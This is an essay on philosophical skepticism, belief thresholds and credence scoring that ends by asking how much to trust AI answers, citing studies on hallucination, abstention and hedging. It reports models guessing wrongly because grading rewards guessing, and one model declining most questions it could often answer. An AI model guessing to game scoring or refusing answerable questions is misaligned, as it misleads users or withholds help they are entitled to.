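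Suppose a skeptic is walking along a coastal path when the ground ahead gives way, and he steps back. On Frede's reading, he believes that there is a drop. On the rustic reading, the look of the drop frightens him, and the fear makes him step back. Many people pull back from the glass floor of a tall tower while feeling sure that it will hold them. An appearance can therefore move a person even against his belief, so stepping back does not prove that the skeptic believes anything.

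But he may then turn round and warn the people behind him, go home by an inland road, and telephone the council the next day, when he can no longer see the drop. A defender of the rustic reading can explain this by a memory that strikes the skeptic in a certain way, a custom of warning others, and a habit of using telephones. Together these have to produce just what a belief that the path is dangerous would produce, and the only reason to prefer them is to avoid the word "belief". As for Barnes's suggestion, conflicting arguments about whether the path had collapsed never troubled the skeptic, so he had nothing to cure and no reason to suspend judgment.

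A skeptical doctor is a realistic case, because Sextus was one. Barnes shows how a rustic might describe Sextus's work. Teaching someone medicine would be like teaching him to ride, because it would give him a skill but no information. Sextus says that a patient's condition leads certain doctors to the treatment, as thirst leads a man to drink. A contraction leads them to dilate, and a discharge leads them to stop it.

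That may fit a surgeon whose hands respond to bleeding before she has thought about it, but it fits prescribing much less well. Suppose a drug's usual dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, and the patient is a child who weighs 20 kilograms. The doctor works out a dose of 300 milligrams, then reads in the child's notes that the drug once gave her a rash, so he chooses another. He did that because of a record of something that happened years ago, not because of anything in her present condition, and he would have acted differently if the notes had named a different drug.

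Sextus allows reasoning of this general kind. He accepts signs that remind people of what they have seen before, as smoke reminds them of fire and a scar of a wound. A rustic skeptic can say that the thought of fire follows the sight of smoke without any inference. Barnes admits that it is hard to read the text this way. Sextus claims to side with ordinary people, and ordinary people who see smoke believe that something is burning. Barnes thinks that if Sextus meant anything else, his language was misleading and perhaps disingenuous.

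The doctor therefore fits Frede's reading best. He can believe from training and experience that a drug brings fevers down while suspending judgment about every theory of how it does so. The Empirical school of ancient medicine likewise relied on observation and rejected theories about the hidden workings of the body. But such a doctor has many beliefs, so if Frede is right about Sextus, the *Outlines* do not describe a life of universal suspension.

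### Beliefs inferred from choices

A skeptic who insists on the rustic reading may say that he has no credences either. Suppose Ana's neighbour claims to have no view about whether it will rain. Rain would ruin his suit, which would cost him £10. He will pay £6 for protection against this, but not £8. Ana also offers to buy from him a ticket that pays her £10 if it rains. He will sell it for £8, but not for £6.

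If he cares only about money and wants to do as well as possible on average, it makes sense to pay £6 to avoid a £10 loss if it rains only if the probability of rain is at least 0.6, and to refuse to pay £8 only if it is at most 0.8. His dealings over the ticket give the same limits. So he is acting like someone whose credence in rain is between 0.6 and 0.8. If the sky clears and he will now pay no more than £1, he is acting like someone whose credence has fallen.

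A single choice would show very little, since he might pay £6 with a credence of only 0.3 if he were especially fond of the suit. But his fondness for it should not affect what he would pay for the ticket, and the more varied his choices, the harder it is to explain them all by his tastes.

The skeptic can fairly reply that a credence of 0.7 is not an outright belief. People insure houses that they believe will not burn down, so taking a precaution against something does not show that one expects it. He could go through life acting on credences without ever forming an outright belief.

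The neighbour will find it harder to maintain that he has no credence at all. He may say that the number only describes his behaviour, as when we say a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold. Frede asks whether the difference between acting *as if* one believed something and acting *because* one believes it matters in practice. It does for a thermostat, which reacts to one reading in one way. But the neighbour's supposed non-belief changes with the forecast, combines with his desires, and affects what he says when someone asks about the weather. I think the natural conclusion is that he has a credence but dislikes calling it one.

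A skeptic might still say that he relies on habit, as a commuter can drive a familiar route while thinking about something else. But Peirce thought that beliefs were largely habits of this kind. And if the road is closed, the commuter needs more than habit to find another way.

Acceptance is a better candidate. A barrister may take it for granted in court that her client is innocent while having no opinion on whether he is, or even doubting it. She plans her questions around his innocence and stops assuming it when she goes home. A skeptic might take everything for granted in this way, as a policy and without any commitment to its truth. But the barrister can do this because she believes other things, such as that she is in court and that certain questions would help an innocent man. If she only accepted those things too, she would need some view of what accepting them was likely to achieve.

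Sá Pereira proposes a kind of acceptance that is involuntary rather than a policy. Because smoke and fire have regularly gone together, the sight of smoke comes to indicate fire to the skeptic, and he acts accordingly without judging that there is a fire. This may accurately describe much of what goes on in people's minds. Whether it describes a life without belief depends largely on whether believing something requires endorsing it on reflection. If it does, the skeptic can have fewer beliefs than other people, but if a belief is any state that represents the world as being a certain way and guides action, he has as many as they do.

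### Impossible or unwise?

The inactivity objection shows at most that nobody can suspend judgment on everything while continuing to act for reasons, as people ordinarily do. It falls short of its intended conclusion, that nobody can suspend judgment on everything, because a person in a coma may believe nothing. But the weaker conclusion is enough to make the skeptic's advice pointless, because anyone capable of following advice would already have some beliefs.

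Whether suspending judgment about everything would be a good idea, if it were possible, is a separate question. Suppose a pill could remove all of Ana's beliefs but leave her able to walk. Hardly anyone would recommend it, since she would soon need friends to keep her from walking off cliffs, as Pyrrho's reportedly did. This argument assumes that falls injure people and that being hurt is bad. It won't persuade a skeptic who suspends judgment about both, but it should persuade Ana, who still believes both before she takes the pill.

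Neither conclusion conflicts with the thesis that no belief is justified. If Hume was right that people cannot stop judging any more than they can stop breathing, they will go on having beliefs whether or not they have good reasons for them. A universal skeptic can take his umbrella, admit that he expects rain, and say that his expectation is as unjustified as everyone else's. The inactivity objection therefore applies only to the practice of suspending judgment.

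### Peace of mind as a reason

Sextus says peace of mind came to the skeptics by chance, once they had suspended judgment. He compares them to the painter Apelles, who could not get the foam on a horse's mouth right. Apelles gave up and threw his sponge at the picture, and the mark it left looked exactly like foam.

His explanation is that people who believe some things are good or bad by nature are always upset. They chase what they think is good, and once they have it, they fear losing it. A skeptic still feels cold and thirst, but he suffers less because he does not also think these are bad by nature. There is some truth in this, since a runner whose legs ache may be less distressed than a patient who takes the same ache for a sign of disease.

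But this supports giving up only certain beliefs about what is good and bad. Ana's belief that seven is prime has never troubled her. Suspending judgment is also often more distressing than believing. A woman waiting for the result of a biopsy has good reason to suspend judgment about whether she is ill, but she badly wants to stop. If the result is good, she will be relieved because she believes it.

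The skeptic also cannot consistently offer peace of mind as a reason for suspending judgment, because he would have to believe that it is worth having and that suspension tends to produce it. Sextus says only that peace of mind followed when skeptics suspended judgment. He compares this to the painter Apelles, who gave up trying to paint the foam on a horse's mouth, threw his sponge at the picture, and produced the effect by chance. But a chance success gives others little reason to expect the same result.

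Peace of mind may also be bad for other people. In another story about Pyrrho, he came across a drowning man and was so undisturbed that he walked on. A Stoic would also have tried to stay calm, but so that he could help. The skeptic Sextus describes might have pulled the man out because custom required it. His calm would then be compatible with decent behaviour, but only where the customs were decent.

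## Does the wish to avoid error favour believing nothing?

Suspending judgment on everything guarantees that a person never believes anything false, whether or not it brings peace of mind. A skeptic could therefore recommend it to anyone who dislikes being wrong. But someone who suspends judgment on everything also never believes anything true, so the recommendation depends on how much true beliefs matter to her and how bad false ones are.

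### James and Clifford

William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), argued that "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!" are separate rules. A person could believe every truth by believing everything, including both that it will rain and that it won't, or avoid every error by believing nothing. Anyone who does neither strikes some balance between the two rules.

James was answering the English mathematician W. K. Clifford. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), Clifford describes a shipowner who talks himself into believing that his old ship is safe, sends it to sea full of emigrants, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford thinks the man would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. He concludes that believing anything without enough evidence is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone". He adds that a man who says he has no time to study the evidence on a question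 should have no time to believe an answer to it either.

James took Clifford to be telling people to believe nothing rather than risk believing a lie. He compared this to a general telling his soldiers to keep out of battle for ever rather than risk a single wound. The comparison is unfair to Clifford, who asked whether his rule would turn people into universal skeptics and answered that it would not. He thought the beliefs people most need, about right and wrong and about how physical things behave, hold up well when people test them. He also thought people often have a duty to act on a probability too weak to justify belief, because acting on it is how they get better evidence. His rule forbids belief on insufficient evidence, so it would lead to universal skepticism only if no evidence were ever sufficient.

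James was also less reckless than he sounds. Where nothing forces a decision, as with most scientific questions, he thought it wise to wait for the evidence, and he saw little harm in having no theory of X-rays. He and Clifford disagreed mainly about questions where we lose something by waiting. Clifford's example also mixes the harm a false belief causes with the badness of its being false, since the shipowner's belief was bad mostly because people drowned. If Ana wrongly believes that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, her belief harms no one and is bad only because it is false. The modern version of James's idea considers only this second kind of badness.

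### How confident should a believer be?

Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, sets out that version, crediting it to Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst. Suppose that a true belief is worth R to Ana, a false one costs her W, and suspending judgment scores 0. If her credence in rain is *r*, she can expect believing in rain to score

*r* × R − (1 − *r*) × W

on average. This is more than 0 when *r* × (R + W) is more than W, so she should believe that it will rain when

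*r* > W/(R + W)

and suspend judgment when *r* is lower. (By the same rule, she should disbelieve that it will rain when her credence in a dry day is above the threshold.)

If a false belief is three times as bad as a true one is good, so that W = 3R, the threshold is 0.75. With a 70 per cent forecast, Ana should suspend judgment, because believing the forecast would score 0.7 − (0.3 × 3), or −0.2, if R is 1. If W is only 2R, the threshold falls to two thirds and she should believe the forecast. The threshold rises to 0.9 if W = 9R, and to 0.999 if W = 999R.

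If someone gives truth no value (R = 0), a belief can lower her score but never raise it, so no policy scores better than suspending judgment on everything, though believing only what is certain would score the same. A person who gives truth some value but cares more and more about error never quite reaches this position. As W grows without limit, the threshold approaches 1, and only certainties pass. If Ana is certain that she exists, she should believe it however much she hates being wrong, because that belief carries no risk. A fallibilist may say that she should be certain of nothing, in which case the two positions are the same in practice.

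For any ordinary weighting, being sure to be wrong about something gives Ana no reason to stop believing things. Easwaran (2016), in *Dr. Truthlove*, imagines an author who believes every claim in her carefully researched book but knows that other books on the subject have turned out to contain errors. Suppose the book makes 300 separate claims, her credence in each is 0.99, and W = 9R. She should expect about three of the claims to be false. Yet each belief has an expected score of 0.99 − (0.01 × 9), or 0.9, so together they have an expected score of 270, while suspending judgment on all of them would score 0.

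If the claims are independent of one another, the chance that at least one is false is about 95 per cent, so by the same rule she should believe that too. Her beliefs then cannot all be true. Isaac Levi's *Gambling with Truth* (1967) had already treated belief as a risk taken for the sake of information. But as Dorst explains in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Levi also required people to believe whatever follows from their beliefs, so the author could not believe all 300 claims and also believe that one is false. Without this requirement, Dorst says, Levi's approach would also have led to a threshold. Easwaran and Dorst drop the requirement because it does not come from the aim of being accurate. I think they are right about this author, since she would lose far more true beliefs than false ones if she gave up 300 well-supported beliefs to be consistent.

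A universal skeptic can object that the formula starts from a credence, and that nobody has good reason for any credence. He may be right, but then he is relying on another argument, such as Agrippa's, and not on the wish to avoid error. If Ana had no credence in rain, she might choose by comparing the worst outcomes. The worst result of believing is −W and that of suspending judgment is 0, so she would suspend judgment on everything that could be false, even if W were tiny. However, this is a strange policy for someone who has some idea of the odds. In a lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner, it would have her refuse a bet that paid her £1,000 if any of 9,999 tickets won and cost her £1 if the other one did.

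### Is one weighting correct?

Dorst points out that if R were larger than W, Ana could gain overall by believing both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails, since exactly one of those beliefs would be true. Nobody thinks this is sensible, so W should be larger than R, which makes a false belief worse than a true one is good.

An upper limit is harder to find. James thought that the balance expresses a person's "passional life", and Pettigrew also allows many weightings. He suggests that W = 3 and R = 2 might be permissible while W = 1,000 and R = 1 might not, but he does not try to settle the matter. If W can permissibly be either 2R or 9R, two people with the same evidence can reasonably differ. Suppose they know that seven of the ten balls in an urn are purple. The bolder person (W = 2R) may believe that the next ball drawn will be purple, while the more cautious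 one (W = 9R) may suspend judgment.

Dorst thinks the weighting also changes with the question. Most people would say they think a coin will land heads at least once in three tosses, which has a probability of 0.875. If a study gave a 0.9 probability that some new particle exists, many of the same people would say they don't yet think it does. A physicist asking whether black holes destroy information has more to gain from a true answer than from the truth that a waste-disposal unit destroys spoons, but a detective looking for a murder weapon has more to gain from the truth about the spoons.

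Schwarz, in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, doubts that we understand R and W well enough to use them as reasons. He can make sense of them only by working backwards from a person's beliefs. If the beliefs fit the evidence in a suitably orderly way, we can find values of R and W that would produce them. But then R and W only describe how cautious Ana already is, so she cannot use them to decide how cautious she should be.

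So nothing seems to make one weighting correct, and someone who cared only about avoiding error would not be contradicting himself. But hardly anyone cares only about that. Ana looks out of the window because she wants to know whether it is raining. If she wanted only to avoid error, she could leave the curtains closed. Sextus cannot easily adopt this weighting, because he says that skeptics are still searching for the truth, and they would have no reason to search if R were 0.

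### Credence without belief

Some philosophers would avoid choosing a threshold by giving up outright belief. Richard Jeffrey, who helped develop the modern theory of credences, proposed that people need only credences, and that these can change without anyone becoming certain of anything. In his best-known example, a man looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Before looking, his credences are 0.3 that it is green, 0.3 that it is blue and 0.4 that it is violet. Afterwards they are 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. He has learned something, but he does not now take any claim about the cloth to be simply true.

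Jeffrey gave a rule for updating other credences after such a change. Suppose the man thinks that a violet cloth has a 0.8 chance of selling tomorrow and that a green or blue one has a 0.4 chance. Before he looked, his credence that it would sell was (0.6 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.8), or 0.56. Now it is (0.95 × 0.4) + (0.05 × 0.8), or 0.42. He needs no certainty about the cloth to make this calculation, although C. I. Lewis had held that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. Avoiding certainty also keeps his credences open to revision. *What I Disbelieve* (2026) notes that a person who follows the ordinary rules of probability can never revise a credence of 1.

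If Ana followed Jeffrey's proposal, she would have no outright beliefs, so in one sense she would believe nothing, and she would never believe anything false. Dorst would deny that she had no beliefs. He thinks that believing something is just having a high enough credence in it, and he points out that it sounds odd to say "The dog is probably outside, but I don't think she is." Others reply that someone with a lottery ticket can be almost sure that it will lose without believing that it will.

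Whoever is right about the word "believe", Ana would not be a universal skeptic. A credence of 0.99 in rain commits her to a good deal, including taking many bets on rain, and it needs support just as a belief does. Although the credence cannot be false, it is far from the truth if it does not rain, so she could still do badly by having it.

### Scoring credences

Meteorologists, and more recently people who test AI systems, often measure that distance with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score for a single claim is the square of the difference between the credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The score for many claims is the average, and lower scores are better. If Ana's credence in rain is 0.9, she scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it doesn't.

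A person who answers 0.5 to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.25, because 0.5 squared is 0.25 whether the answer is yes or no. Now take a forecaster whose 0.9 forecasts come true 90 per cent of the time. On those forecasts he scores

(0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.81) = 0.09

which is much better, even though one forecast in ten goes badly wrong.

A credence of 0.5 does protect people who are too sure of themselves. If only half of the forecaster's 0.9 forecasts came true, he would score 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 he would get by always forecasting 0.5. But he can be quite overconfident and still do better than 0.25, as long as more than 70 per cent of those forecasts come true. If 75 per cent do, he scores 0.21.

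One might expect James's two aims to reappear here, with cautious people keeping their credences nearer to 0.5. Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, shows that they do not in the standard theory. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of *r* and Ana has a credence of *x*. Her expected Brier score is

*r*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *r*)*x*² = (*x* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)

She can change only the first part, (*x* − *r*)², which is smallest when *x* equals *r*. So if the evidence supports 0.7, her credence should be 0.7.

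Scores with this property are called strictly proper, and there are many of them. Some penalise confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, but Ana should expect to do best with 0.7 on all of them. Other scores are usually excluded because they would make people change their credences without new evidence. For instance, if the penalty were the unsquared distance from the truth, Ana could expect a penalty of 0.42 with a credence of 0.7 but only 0.3 with a credence of 1, so she would have to become certain of rain because of a 70 per cent forecast. If the score must be strictly proper, disliking error gives Ana no reason to move her credence from 0.7 to 0.5, although it may still give her a reason not to believe outright that it will rain.

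### Well calibrated and uninformative

A person is well calibrated when their stated confidence matches the share of claims at that confidence that prove true. For example, 90 per cent of a well-calibrated forecaster's 0.9 forecasts come true. Calibration seems like something a careful person should want, and someone who doubts everything can be perfectly calibrated.

Suppose 50 of 100 claims are true, and Doris and Felix, who don't know which, each assign a credence to every claim. Doris gives them all 0.5. Felix gives 0.9 to 50 claims, of which 45 are true, and 0.1 to the other 50, of which 5 are true. Both are perfectly calibrated, because the share of true claims at each credence equals that credence. But Felix has a Brier score of 0.09, which is better than Doris's 0.25 because lower scores mean more accurate credences.

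Felix and Doris differ in discrimination, the ability to give higher credences to true claims than to false ones. In 1973 Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, showed how to divide the Brier score into parts. On a balanced set like this one, the score is 0.25, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a reward for sorting the claims into groups that differ in how often they are true. Neither person incurs a penalty. The claims in Felix's two groups are true 90 and 10 per cent of the time, each 0.4 away from the average of 0.5, so his reward is 0.4 squared, or 0.16. Doris gets no reward because she put all the claims into one group.

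Her perfect record also requires no knowledge of the claims. Anyone can balance a set of claims by adding the denial of each one, such as "It will not rain on Tuesday" next to "It will rain on Tuesday". Exactly half of the claims will then be true, so answering 0.5 throughout gives perfect calibration. The trouble with universal doubt is that a person who doubts everything equally cannot tell true claims from false ones, even though she can be perfectly calibrated.

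A skeptic will ask how anybody knows that Felix can, since scoring him requires knowing which claims were true. The question is fair, and the Brier score does not resolve it. But it does not support Doris's policy as a way to avoid error, because someone who cannot tell how well Felix is doing also cannot tell that Doris is doing better.

### Three outcomes

Doris's credences also become inconsistent when a question has more than two answers. *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* describes a light that flashes red, blue or green each time someone presses a button, and compares probability to a lump of clay that one has to divide among the colours. If Doris gives 0.5 to each colour, she has used one and a half lumps, but her credences should add up to 1 because the three colours exclude one another.

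This mistake makes her less accurate whichever colour comes up. Her Brier penalties for the three claims "It will be red", "It will be blue" and "It will be green" are 0.25 each, or 0.75 in total. If she had given each claim a probability of a third, her penalties would have been (2/3)² for the true claim and (1/3)² for each of the two false ones, or about 0.67 in total. She can work this out before anyone presses the button.

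If she does switch to thirds, she is no longer undecided about everything, because she has a credence of two thirds that the light will not be red. Treating 10,000 lottery tickets evenly likewise gives her a credence of 0.9999 that any particular ticket will lose. It is also not obvious which possibilities she should treat evenly. Pettigrew describes a six-year-old who knows only that Joe, Donald and Jo are running for president. He could give each of them a third. Or he could first split his credence evenly between Joe winning and Joe losing, and then split the second half evenly between the other two, giving Joe a half and the others a quarter each.

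Spreading credence evenly can also prevent learning. Schwarz imagines someone stranded on an island where the first 17 birds she sees are green. She should become more confident that the next one will be green. But suppose there are five possible colours, and she began by giving equal credence to every possible sequence of them. Among the sequences that start with 17 green birds, each colour is equally common for the next bird, so her credence that it will be green is still one fifth, as it was before she saw any birds.

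A strong enough aversion to error might lead a person to start by spreading their credence evenly. An answer of 0.5 to a yes-or-no question guarantees a Brier score of 0.25, whereas any other answer risks a worse one. In Pettigrew's theory, people choose their first credences before they have any probabilities to go by, and those who give great weight to bad outcomes must spread their credence evenly. Schwarz objects that such people would be radical skeptics, unable to learn anything beyond their immediate evidence. He thinks people should give less weight to outlandish possibilities from the start, even without evidence against them. A skeptic will not grant this, since the vat argument takes the vat and the ordinary world to be equally worthy of belief. But Schwarz has shown that an even spread rules out learning from green birds as well as from whatever evidence there is about vats.

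### Credences with no definite value

Perhaps Doris should not choose a number. Many philosophers think that a person with little evidence can have a vague credence, which covers a range of values. It is like a committee whose members each have a precise credence, and the person has a definite view only where all the members agree. If her credence is maximally vague, the committee has a member for every value between 0 and 1.

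This fits suspension of judgment better than a credence of 0.5 does, and it handles the three colours, because Doris can be maximally vague about each of them. She still has some definite views, since every committee member gives zero credence to the light being both red and blue. But it has a serious drawback called belief inertia.

Suppose a coin is biased to land either heads nine times in ten or tails nine times in ten. Ana starts with a credence of 0.5 that it favours heads. Each head multiplies the odds of this by nine, so her credence should be 0.9 after one head and about 0.99 after two.

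Doris starts with a committee whose members hold every credence strictly between 0 and 1. When the coin lands heads ten times in a row, each member multiplies their odds by nine ten times, or by about 3.5 billion in total. Every member is now more confident that the coin favours heads. But a member who began with odds of 1 to 3.5 billion is now at a credence of 0.5, and another who began with even longer odds is now at 0.01. The committee still covers every value between 0 and 1, and another thousand heads would not narrow that range.

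One reply is to leave the most extreme members off the committee. If Doris starts with a range from 0.1 to 0.9, one head moves it to between 0.5 and 0.99, and two heads move the whole range to 0.9 or higher. This works well, but it means she began with the view that neither kind of coin was very improbable. A skeptic would want to know why she excluded the extreme members.

Another reply is to dismiss members who predict badly. A member who began with a credence of one in a billion that the coin favours heads thought ten heads in a row extremely unlikely. If Doris dismisses everyone who gave that result less than a tenth of the best predictor's probability, only members who started at about 0.1 or higher remain, and all of them are now nearly certain that the coin favours heads. So she can start out maximally vague and still learn. But she has to decide how badly a member must predict to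 be dismissed, which is a judgment about what the evidence shows, and a person with no views at all could not make it.

The philosopher James Joyce, who defends vague credences, accepts the result for extreme cases. He argues that to learn from evidence, a person needs some prior view about how it bears on the question, and someone who is completely ignorant has none. That seems right, but people are rarely so ignorant about coins or the weather, so belief inertia is no objection to vague credences in general. A universal skeptic could also accept Joyce's answer and recommend this state of complete ignorance. But he could not then explain, as Sextus does, that he suspended judgment because he weighed the considerations on both sides and found them equal, since in that state he would have suspended judgment whatever the considerations were.

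## How much should one believe of what an AI system says?

Researchers have tested AI systems on thousands of questions with known answers, so few people need to start from complete ignorance about them. If Ana asks a chatbot about a medicine, she can ignore its answers, accept them all, or trust some more than others. Ignoring them all is universal skepticism applied to a single source, and it has the same appeal, because a chatbot cannot mislead someone who never believes it.

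One could build a chatbot on the same principle. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, would make no errors if it answered every question with "I don't know". It would also be useless. Real models tend to answer even when they don't know. One model, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

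Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. For a simplified case, Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of such facts a model gets wrong after this stage should be at least roughly the share that appears only once in its training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20 per cent of birthdays. It should rarely go wrong about national capitals, which appear many times. Later training aims to remove these errors, but Ana still has some reason to trust a chatbot more about the capital of Peru than about a local councillor's date of birth.

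The other cause they identify is the way people grade models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of earning a point, and under this grading it never scores lower than admitting ignorance.

### Making mistakes cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, with each question, to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *t* is 0.75, a mistake loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right would then expect to gain 0.8 − (0.2 × 3), or 0.2 points, by answering. With a 70 per cent chance, it should abstain. Likewise, Ana should suspend judgment on a 70 per cent forecast if she thinks a false belief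 is three times as bad as a true one is good.

The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three columns show what each model would score per 100 questions under different penalties.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
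|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, o4-mini scores slightly higher, although it made almost three times as many mistakes. With a penalty of 1 or more, the best policy in the table is to answer nothing. This result, which a universal skeptic might welcome, depends on a test full of obscure questions and on two models that had no information about the penalty.

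In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues told four leading models of late 2025 the scoring rule. All four abstained more often as the penalty for a mistake rose. They all scored above zero when the penalty was the equivalent of 1 point but below zero when it was 3 or 9, so they still answered too many questions at the higher penalties.

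The same paper describes a simple remedy in which the model answers a question twice and abstains if the answers conflict. On SimpleQA, with no scoring rule stated, this cut the wrong answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 28 to 9 per cent, but its right answers also fell, from 71 to 61 per cent. That would lower its score under ordinary grading, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the score rises from 43 to 52 points per 100 questions. Ana can do much the same by asking her question again in a new conversation.

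### When a model abstains or hedges

A model can follow a confidence target only if something in it distinguishes its likely successes from its likely failures. There is evidence that some models can make this distinction. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. After adjustment, this confidence closely predicted how often the model was right and how often it abstained.

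A model may have such a signal and still not use it well. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models, which are much weaker than the leading ones. With *t* at 0.75, they abstained on 20 per cent of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they abstained on 91 per cent. But with that line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference. The offer of a way out changed the models' behaviour, but the stakes hardly did. One model declined 483 of 500 questions at a target of 0.5, although it got 32 per cent of those 483 right when Moon made it answer.

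Moon got better results by not letting the models decide whether to answer. He asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its earlier answer was correct. He turned its response into a probability by comparing such responses with the facts, and kept the answer only if the probability exceeded *t*. At a target of 0.5, this method answered 46 per cent of the questions and got 71 per cent of those right. The models with the "I abstain" line answered only 7 per cent and got 82 per cent of those right. Per 100 questions, Moon's method gave about 33 right answers and 13 wrong ones, compared with 6 right and 1 wrong, so it does better if each mistake loses 1 point.

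However, the adjustment did not always carry over to new material. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another at a target of 0.75, it did worse than abstaining on everything. With the two sets swapped, it was too cautious, though it still beat the "I abstain" line at 0.5. Ana should therefore be careful with a stated confidence of 90 per cent, even from a model whose 90 per cent claims have proved accurate on another subject.

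Most people see only the wording of an answer, which may or may not express doubt. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for expressions of doubt in the wrong answers of 18 recent models. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39 per cent of the cases they failed, Google's in 14 per cent and OpenAI's in 7 per cent. Models declined to give a definite answer in only 4 per cent of wrong responses.

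These figures do not show how much a hedge should worry Ana, because Kelly and colleagues did not count hedges in correct answers. Suppose a model gets 70 of 1,000 answers wrong and hedges on 27 of those 70. If it also hedges on 47 of its 930 correct answers, then 27 of its 74 hedged answers (36 per cent) are wrong, compared with under 5 per cent of the rest, so a hedge is a valuable warning. If it instead hedges on 39 per cent of its correct answers, the same rate as for its wrong ones, a hedged answer is no more likely to be wrong than any other.

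### One discount for every answer

Ana might decide to treat all AI systems alike and give every answer the same moderate credence. She would then ignore differences in reliability like those reported in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. Most of the calculations would take a world expert up to about a day. Each agent could search the web and write programs, and each attempted the full set once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, and the others solved 46, 34, 27 and 21.

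Together the five agents got 177 of 250 answers right, or about 71 per cent. If Ana gives every answer a credence of 0.71, she is well calibrated overall. But she is far too doubtful of GPT-6 Astra, which was right 98 per cent of the time, and far too trusting of the weakest agent, which was right 42 per cent of the time. Her Brier score is 0.21. If she gives each agent's answers a credence equal to that agent's success rate, her score improves to 0.16. She would need the test results to do this, and a second run might give slightly different ones.

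Always siding with human experts over a machine would also have misled her. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but when they and the experts looked again, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. The agent had been right in every one of these cases. They looked again because the answers disagreed, so if an expert and the agent had made the same mistake, probably nobody would have noticed. Other physics tests may have similar problems, and *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading exposed broken evaluations.

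A system that is excellent at physics can still fail at tasks most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues wrote short questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and chose ones that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. The researchers then tested four versions of each question, with four tries at each version. The same five models got all sixteen tries right for an average of 86 per cent of the questions.

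If Ana asks one such question, the single-try figure is the relevant one, but she should care more about the 86 per cent if she sets up a program to ask the model similar questions all day without anyone looking.

The errors also cluster on particular questions. If a model with 97 per cent accuracy made mistakes independently, it would get sixteen tries in a row right only about 61 per cent of the time. The best models do much better than that because of this clustering. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Asking again can therefore expose many errors, but the model may also repeat the same wrong answer.

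Ana cannot easily predict from her own experience which questions a model will find hard. About 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, for example by miscounting overlapping keys on a ring. People found the mathematical and reasoning questions hardest and the visual ones easiest, and for the models the order was reversed. She would do better to keep separate records of a model's accuracy on pictures and on logic than to trust it less on whatever she finds difficult herself.

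### A warning beside every answer

Many people want chatbots to carry a general warning that AI systems make mistakes, or want publishers to label text as "AI-generated". Such a warning is true, but it appears beside correct and incorrect answers alike, so it does not help a reader tell them apart, and it can make her believe less of everything.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how reliable the source is. Suppose a true belief scores 1 point, a false one loses 3, and Ana would believe all 100 of a source's answers if she were not warned. If the source is right 98 per cent of the time, she would score 98 − (2 × 3), or 92. A warning that makes her reject half the answers at random would reduce this to 46 on average. If the source is right 42 per cent of the time, she would score 42 − (58 × 3), or −132. The same warning would raise this to −66 on average, but she would score 0 if she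 ignored the source completely. A warning that lowers belief in true and false answers equally therefore helps only when believing nothing from the source would help more.

A more specific warning can work better. A note that the model often miscounts partly hidden objects gives Ana a reason to check one answer but not the others. A test of whether a label works should measure belief in true claims as well as false ones, because readers who believe fewer false claims may simply have become more doubtful of everything.

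### Checking a proof and reading an explanation

Sometimes Ana does not need to trust the AI system at all. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published a formal proof of the result. A formal proof can be read by a program called a proof checker, which accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

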